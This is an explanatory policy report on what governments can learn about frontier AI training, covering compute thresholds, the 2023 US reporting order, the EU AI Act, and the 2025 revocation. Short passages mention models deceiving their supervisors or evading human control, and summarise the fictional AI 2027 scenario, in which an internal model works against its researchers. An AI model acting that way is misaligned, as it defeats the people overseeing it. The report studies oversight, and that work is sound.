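# What governments can see of frontier AI training: reporting duties and incident disclosure

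## What a government can know about frontier AI training

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them on very large computer clusters and sell access to them. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and California have each made rules requiring such companies to tell public authorities something about the models they train or about what goes wrong with them. Visibility means what a government knows, or can find out in time to act, about the training, testing and internal use of frontier models. Most of that knowledge comes from inside the companies, and officials often have no other source for it.

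### From plan to release

A frontier model begins as a plan. The developer chooses how many parameters the model will have (the adjustable numbers that hold whatever it learns), how much data it will learn from and how many chips to set aside. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that companies do this planning with care, since a state-of-the-art run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. An official outside the company may notice a new data centre or a large chip order. The official cannot see which model the chips are for, how big it will be or when training starts. Even a change of timetable is invisible until somebody announces it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive did so: the company would move the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development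 outpacing human control?*

The training run comes next. It starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token) trillions of times and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out longer tasks. From outside, all this looks like a building that uses a lot of electricity. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows how much computing the developer bought. Only the developer's staff know what data went in, whether the run failed and restarted, and how the partly trained model behaved.

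Staff test the model during and after the training run to see whether it can help someone break into a network or build a weapon, and whether it deceives the people supervising it. An official does not see the scores or which tests staff chose to run, and an outsider would find the choice of tests harder to reconstruct than any score.

Companies use many models internally before anyone outside can use them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why governments can see the least at this stage. Employees often use versions without the refusal training of the public product, and the company may let a model edit experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use doesn't bring the user complaints, academic tests and press coverage that follow a public release. The model may also change continuously, without numbered versions, so a description that was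 accurate in March may be out of date by May.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information a developer could give officials about internal use into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In Washington, mandatory disclosure of internal use was still a proposal in October 2026. That month, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make firms disclose how they use AI to build new models.

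Everyone can see when a model is released, but outsiders see only the product and whatever test results the company chose to publish. Kwon and Casper compare this with two older industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing. Regulators in those industries know a good deal before the public faces any risk, while regulators of frontier AI learn most of what they know when the product is released.

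### Training compute

One fact about a model is available early, and lawmakers have built a good deal on it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) take place when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out the correction. The European Commission's guidelines, as reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the Commission's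 figure. A model with 140 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens would reach about 10^25, the compute threshold in the EU AI Act. The US order of 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can make this calculation from its own records without seeing the model's design, so an authority could in principle check a developer's figure against the cloud company's.

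The developer knows the inputs to both calculations at the planning stage, because it has to choose the model's size and data and book the chips. It learns what the model can do only in testing, and sometimes later. Compute is attractive as a legal trigger mainly because it can be known before the model's capabilities are, but this is also its weakness. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three correlations: more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these is tight, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for officials to examine, and would generally base the choice of safety measures on better evidence.

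A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP this year would need 10^25 next year and fall below the EU's threshold the year after. Sources also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent more compute, while a recital of the EU AI Act includes post-training as well. The 1 per cent figure looks dated now that developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from trial and reward.

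### How information reaches an official

A notification duty requires a company to tell an authority that a model or training run exists or is planned, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this duty applies during development. A provider must give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, and must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Governments could require similar reports about equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs alongside notice of training runs. Authorities would have little to read, because the same paper estimates that only a few companies could carry out frontier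 runs, and only once or twice a year.

An incident-reporting duty applies when a harm or failure defined by law occurs, so a lack of reports is hard to interpret. There may have been no incident, nobody may have noticed one, or someone at the company may have decided that the event didn't meet the definition. Near misses, events that could have caused reportable harm but did not, can go entirely unreported. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report them, and notes that the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

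Published documents, such as the "system cards" that companies issue with new models, are available to officials and the public at the same time, and rivals and academics can find mistakes in them. But a company will leave out whatever it considers secret or dangerous to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a "trust but verify" approach, accepting publication as a starting point and adding third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections for verification.

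An official who demands information from a company chooses the question, and the company must answer. The official can learn things the company did not think worth reporting, but has to know enough to ask about them.

Any of these arrangements can sound strong in summary and turn out weak in its details. Five questions bring the details out:

1. What triggers the duty? It may be a number, a date or a harm. It may also be a loose word: Kwon and Casper observe that the frontier AI laws of California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) both rely on the term "extensively" for internal use, and neither defines it.
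2. Who must report? Usually the developer, though a cloud company or a business that uses the model may know something the developer does not.
3. How soon? For incidents, New York's law allows 72 hours and California's allows 15 days. It matters whether the clock starts at the event or at its discovery.
4. What does the report contain? *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no consensus on how much technical detail to require, or how much a first report should have to explain about causes. Even an incident's "end date" could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped.
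5. Who can check it?

Most arrangements are weakest on verification. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either state's law. Companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but a company may limit what its auditors examine. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had restricted outside reviewers of a July incident to data from a single week. Authorities also need staff to check what companies tell them. The US centre that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are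 Reporting* (2026).

### Seeing and acting

A government's ability to learn of a dangerous model is separate from its power to do anything about it. A state can have both, neither or only one, so even a state with ample powers may never learn that the model exists.

The nuclear regulator can both see what a plant is doing and intervene, because its inspectors are on site and it can order a reactor to shut down. Barnett gives the hardest case of a government that can see but not intervene. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the full set of parameter values), officials can download and study the model, but they cannot recall the other copies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give regulators the power to request code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper object that regulators must already know which company to investigate, and they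 would have no sign of a system used only inside a company. A government can neither see nor stop a group that trains a model on smuggled chips in a country that refuses inspection.

Proposals for new law often include both the capacity to know about training and the capacity to intervene in it, without distinguishing them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's plans of November 2026 included independent monitors in the laboratories and emergency shutdowns. The state could adopt either one alone. Monitors alone would keep it well informed, but it would need another way to intervene, while a state with only shutdowns would rely on others to tell it when to use them.

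A government's access to information is not completely separate from its legal power. Demanding information is itself an exercise of that power, and companies have more reason to be candid with an authority that could penalize them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. A government must also understand what it receives, since an office can be given an honest test result and fail to grasp it. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence and governance capacity (resources and legal authority) as separate things a government needs before it can use reports.

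### What officials know in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast published in April 2025, explores how events might depend on who knows what. In February 2027, a company called OpenBrain shows a new model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, partly because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. By May, the President has been briefed on the model's successor. The British government knows nothing of this. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as external release only, so the promise never took effect.

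In September, OpenBrain's researchers gather evidence that Agent-4, a model used only inside the company, is working against them. They write an internal memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes government employees and company managers. The researchers urge the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

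In this fictional scenario, the White House has most of the relevant power well before the leak, and officials have already discussed nationalising OpenBrain in February. They know that advanced models exist and roughly how capable they are, but they lack the evidence of safety problems. In August, OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are thoroughly tested and obedient. The leaked memo contains the missing evidence, and its publication makes inaction politically difficult, though the White House is already growing nervous before it appears. The scenario is useful mainly for illustrating how a government can receive regular briefings and still not learn about serious safety problems.

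### The argument of *The Closing Window*

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they one day decided they had to. He concludes that restraint is far easier before a dangerous model exists than after. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

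Officials therefore need to know early. Barnett argues that if governments lack visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with whistleblower protections. He suggests audits, staff interviews and resident inspectors as further steps.

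Officials seem unlikely at present to miss the existence of a model from one of the largest American companies, since most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett acknowledges. They are more likely to be unaware of what a known company's newest model can do. But chips are spreading and training is getting more efficient, and both trends make it easier to hide a model altogether.

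A harder problem for the argument is that a government with good information may still not know when to act. Barnett concedes that it is hard to infer levels of risk from test results and that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early. Someone who thinks catastrophic models are a long way off will reject that conclusion. But the case for mandatory reports does not depend on it, because a government would need much the same test results to establish that a model is safe.

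## The 2023 US order: reporting training runs above a compute threshold

The United States acted first, through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require AI companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, after it had been in force for little more than a year.

### What companies had to report

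An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and it can impose duties on private companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep industry supplying the Korean War. Presidents mostly use the Act to make manufacturers fill government orders first. Section 705, a less familiar part, lets the president demand information from any person for the purposes of the Act. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

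*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters and suited a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it could, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request.

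These companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and the physical and computer security around it. They had to state who owned and held each model's weights, and how they protected them. They had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it.

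Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

These requirements amount to a notification duty. Section 4.2 did not require companies to report incidents, although a company that lost control of its weights would presumably have had to correct its account of who possessed them. Companies also did not have to report how they used a model internally.

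### The interim thresholds

Nobody can tell from a training plan whether the finished model will be able to help build a weapon, so a company could not use the definition alone to decide when to report. The order therefore directed the Secretary to set and regularly update technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Interim figures applied until the Secretary set those conditions. The Bureau's proposed rule of September 2024 kept most of those figures.

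| Trigger | Interim test in the 2023 order | Test in the 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | In a single data centre, with links faster than 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Links faster than 300 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second |
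| Foreign customer of a US cloud company | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the order's test | Not covered |

The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the count by training in whole-number arithmetic. The threshold was a thousand times lower for biological models, which learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences. Even a comparatively small one could pose the dangers the order was meant to address.

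A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At half that speed, the run would take about 23 days. A cluster at the threshold would need some 320,000 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's calculation. A smaller cluster could also complete a reportable run, given more time. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the model.

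### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign company can train a model on American chips by renting them over the internet. Section 4.2 dealt with this in separate paragraphs and under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. These paragraphs relied on the emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

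The Secretary had 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Each report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report the same information to the cloud company, which would have to cut off any reseller that refused. Within 180 days, the Secretary also had to propose rules requiring resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of names, payment details and internet addresses.

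Under these paragraphs, the cloud company, not the developer, would have told the government about a training run. The interim test was narrower than the domestic one because a foreign run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster that met the order's criteria. A customer using a slower cluster could therefore have trained an equally large model without triggering a report.

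### The rule proposed in September 2024

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" but left the dates and forms to be settled later. The Bureau released its proposal on 9 September 2024, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. The duty would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify the Bureau if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months.

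Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Suppose a developer decided in March to begin a large run in September. Its April notice would cover everything planned until 15 October, so the Bureau would learn of the run about five months before it began. If the developer decided in late April to start in early June, its first notice would be due on 15 July, six weeks after the run began. The six-month horizon therefore gives the Bureau advance notice only when companies plan further ahead than the next filing date. They would usually do so for a very large run, because they have to secure the chips.

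The notice would only prompt the Bureau to send questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and the Bureau could repeat this step until it was satisfied. The Bureau could also ask for clarification, and the company would have seven days to reply each time unless the Bureau granted an extension. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

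The questions had to cover the subjects in the order and "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, but they could also go beyond those topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the rule would require little more from companies than an email or two every few months, but would give the Bureau an extremely broad and flexible source of information. For instance, officials could have asked about internal use, which the order had not listed.

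The proposal was weaker on verification. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect premises and records and to take sworn testimony, but the rule relied on written answers, with possible civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance. In its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked for two other sources of information: a confidential channel for employees to report risks independently of their employers, and a registry of large collections of chips.

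In their comments, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to request only standardised information relevant to national security.

### What companies reported in 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The law firm Akin's summary of her remarks, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), mentions notice of large training runs and information on safety tests.

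The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a "pilot survey" and proposed regular reporting. Three days after the survey went out, however, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) had said that companies "now must share this information" and "must likewise report large computing clusters", which a reader would have taken for a standing duty.

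The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the department had already collected initial survey responses from major developers and computing providers. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. The proposed rule does not give the number of companies that replied or describe anything the Bureau learned from them. In the September press release, Raimondo and two of her officials all talked about what reporting would achieve in future.

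In the proposal, the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is oddly wide, because the Bureau had sent a mandatory questionnaire to the obvious candidates more than seven months earlier. It may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers, or it may have been unsure. It also noted that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed, so the survey can have covered few, if any, finished models above the threshold. The survey's main value was probably what companies disclosed about their plans, security and hardware.

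The quarterly duty and the cloud-customer duty were both still proposals at the end of 2024. The White House had announced the cloud-customer duty in January as a draft rule. In October, Bullock expected the Bureau to put some version of the quarterly rule into force soon, unless the next administration changed course.

### A worked example

Take a language model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The standard approximation gives its pre-training compute:

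6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the EU's threshold and 10 per cent below the American one. A developer that stopped there would not have had to report the model under the US order, though it might have had to report a computing cluster.

If reinforcement learning adds another 15 per cent, the total rises to 1.035 × 10^26 operations. The order's interim test applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which most naturally means the total, so the model would have been reportable. The proposed rule is less clear. It defines training to include both pre-training and later stages such as reinforcement learning, but the trigger is a "training run" above 10^26. The text does not specify whether two stages months apart are one run or two, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have argued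 that they were two.

A biological model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, would use about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is over the lower threshold. It would have too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the interim test covered "any model" above the threshold, so the company would presumably have had to report it.

### Why use compute at all

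The main advantage of using compute as the measure is that the developer in this example knows the figure before training starts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is detectable, can be denied to others, and depends on a concentrated chip industry. Officials would find it much harder to check a company's forecast of how well its next model will understand virology than to check its compute.

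A high threshold also exempts small firms. The Bureau described every company likely to report as a well-resourced technology company, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If all 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, which would cost very little compared with a large training run. A lower threshold would therefore have been affordable, even if it produced some unnecessary reports. Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a first filter fits this kind of duty particularly well, because a company included by mistake only has to answer questions.

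The more serious mistakes are the models that the filter misses.

### Efficiency and the direction of updates

The slowest rate of efficiency gain that Barnett cites is a factor of three a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take under 4 × 10^24 three years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

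The order allowed for at least part of this by making the Secretary responsible for regular updates, which could raise or lower the threshold. It has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, but rise as chips become cheaper if the aim is to cover only the few largest developers. The Bureau seems to have intended the second, because it wrote that future updates might limit the number of additional companies affected. A rising threshold stops covering models with last year's dangerous capability just as more companies become able to build them. Officials could defend that choice on the grounds that they understand the newest capabilities least, but they would need some other way of monitoring older ones.

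### Newer models with less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best example for critics of the threshold. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. It probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding. A threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have required a report on GPT-4.5 but not on the more capable GPT-5.

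Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to changes in post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these techniques, developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. In the same proportions, a run of 10^26 operations would shrink to about 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

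GPT-5 fit a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold each year. Some of the largest models were not especially good. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used far more compute than most rivals but did not clearly outperform the best of them.

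Defenders of the threshold can point out that this was partly a matter of timing. Post-training had started from a small base, and Epoch AI thought it could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year before it took up a large part of the training budget. It therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The proposed rule would also have counted post-training, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by shifting compute there. These points apply to the very largest models, but a company that used the compute savings to match last year's leader while staying below the threshold would still not have had to report.

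Another difficulty is deciding which computing to count. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, but much of OpenAI's spending on research computing paid for experiments. That spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the company's newest model was smaller than its predecessor by the order's measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can fail, and notes that regulators also set thresholds by revenue and expenditure. Either of those would still have covered OpenAI.

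### Inference and distillation

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by using more computing power for inference, which means running the model. The model can then reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference. These figures are hypothetical, but it is hard to dispute that more inference can reduce the training a capability needs. The same paper finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference.

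*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many methods eventually stop benefiting from extra inference, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research. Somebody who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one to cover some models trained with less compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would include inference in the measure itself. That seems harder to do in advance, because the amount of inference depends on customers and can change daily. An official who wanted to know about inference would do better to ask how much compute the developer allowed the model during its safety tests.

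The other way to stay under the threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gets much of the large model's performance with a fraction of the compute. If one company trains both, it should at least have to report the large model. But if a company distils a rival's model, its own training run could be far too small to report. Epoch AI raises the possibility of adding the large model's compute to the small model's total, but leaves the question open. The company distilling the model would often not know how much compute its rival had used.

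These objections apply much more strongly to using the threshold to identify dangerous models than to using it to identify companies that officials should talk to. A large developer might have had to report because of its clusters alone, even in a year when it trained nothing above 10^26 operations. Once the developer had given notice, the Bureau could have asked about all its dual-use models, which the proposed rule defined without reference to compute. If officials had asked, OpenAI could not have avoided questions about GPT-5 by training it with less compute. But a newcomer that distilled a capable model on modest hardware would not have had to notify the Bureau, and so would not have been asked about its model.

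### Whether the Defense Production Act authorised the duty

Critics also argued that the president lacked the authority to require these reports. Republican politicians attacked the use of the Defense Production Act soon after Biden issued the order, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, said the Act was an emergency statute that should not be used for peacetime regulation.

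Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, gives the fullest version of the argument. Section 705 allows the president to collect information needed for "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, which is meant to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for its defence. Presidents have used the Act for minerals, pipelines, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation. She added that courts might apply the "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it.

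Bullock accepted that the use was novel but thought it lawful. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a study of artificial intelligence in 1994, but the text does not rule out continuous collection. Congress has also widened "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have relied on the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock and colleagues had already listed the Act among the most promising powers for AI oversight.

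The Bureau kept its justification close to the statute. It argued that makers of military equipment and security software would need advanced models, so the government had to know how many American companies could build them, whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an adversary might do with them.

Bullock has the better case on the order's text. Mehra says that the reporting duty rested on vague concerns about ethics and bias, but the passages she quotes come from the order's general statement of policy. Section 4.2, which sets out the duty, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Her point about future regulation is harder to answer, and Bullock somewhat supports it by welcoming the rule as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", which a sceptical judge could have quoted. Any lawsuit would probably have had to come from one of the few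 companies with something to report, and none of them seemed interested in suing.

Mehra suggested that a court would probably still uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the president tied it to specific foreign threats. The Trump administration later considered going much further. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, which Republicans had called "overreach", while Hegseth was apparently threatening to use its core power of compulsion. Rozenshtein also thought that Biden's precedent would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

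## The revocation of 2025 and what US federal officials learn since

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. Since then, no federal law has required companies to tell the federal government about the models they train. Federal officials learn mostly what developers agree to show them, usually shortly before a release.

### Two orders in four days

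Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. His stated reasons concern diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and AI appears only in the list of cancelled orders (Federal Register, 2025). The heads of two White House councils were to review everything agencies had done under those orders and undo it where appropriate.

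Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January and dealt only with AI. It directed three of the president's advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that might hinder America's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so.

A president can revoke an executive order, including a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress, public consultation or a finding that the policy failed. The law firm Linklaters (2026) says of one of Trump's later orders that he or a successor could repeal it "very easily at any time".

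A finished regulation would have lasted somewhat longer. To repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review, which takes months. But where an agency could not undo an action at once, Order 14179 required it to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. So even a final reporting rule might have lost much of its effect within weeks, if its terms allowed exemptions. A duty that Congress had written into a statute would have been much harder to remove.

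### The two proposed rules

There was no final regulation to repeal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had only proposed its quarterly reporting rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but that entry relies on a copy from November 2024. The Bureau does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal since.

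The same seems to have happened to the cloud-customer rule. Its identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 and which is not on the revocation list, so Commerce could finish that part without reviving anything of Biden's. The duty to report foreign training runs, however, came from Biden's order.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim Commerce rule of 16 November 2026 on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. The rule seems aimed at stopping such rentals, whereas under the 2024 proposal officials would have learned about training on American clouds.

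The revocation also left the underlying legal power in place. Trump's list covers only orders and memoranda from 2021 onwards, so it does not include the older order that gave Commerce the Defense Production Act's power to demand information. The Bureau could presumably still send AI companies another mandatory survey as long as Congress keeps the Act in force, though it is no longer instructed to do so.

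### The reasons for revocation and the case against it

In order 14179, Trump called the old policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and said that AI systems should be free from ideological bias. In a June 2026 order, he again took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. Neither argument fits the reporting duty well, since the duty concerned national defence and would have cost the companies little. The administration could have argued more persuasively that the Defense Production Act was the wrong statute, as Republican critics had said in 2023, or that reports would lead to licensing.

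Critics of the voluntary approach include Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, who argued in November 2026 that voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he added that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

The administration's own actions give the critics some support. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would give a model called Mythos to selected partners so they could strengthen their cyber defences before such capabilities spread. By May the White House had drafted an order to let officials see such models early. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the resulting order a "notable departure" for a deregulatory administration.

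The old duty would not necessarily have given anyone warning of Mythos. The Bureau could have learned from a quarterly notice that Anthropic was training a large model, and officials could then have asked for its cybersecurity results. It is much less certain that they would have asked in time or understood the answer.

### Models above 10^26 operations

The revocation came just as models were beginning to cross the compute threshold. No model on the market in January 2025 was clearly above it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly 4 or 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which seems to make it the first model clearly over the threshold. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about four weeks after the revocation, so most of the training must have happened while Biden's order was still in force.

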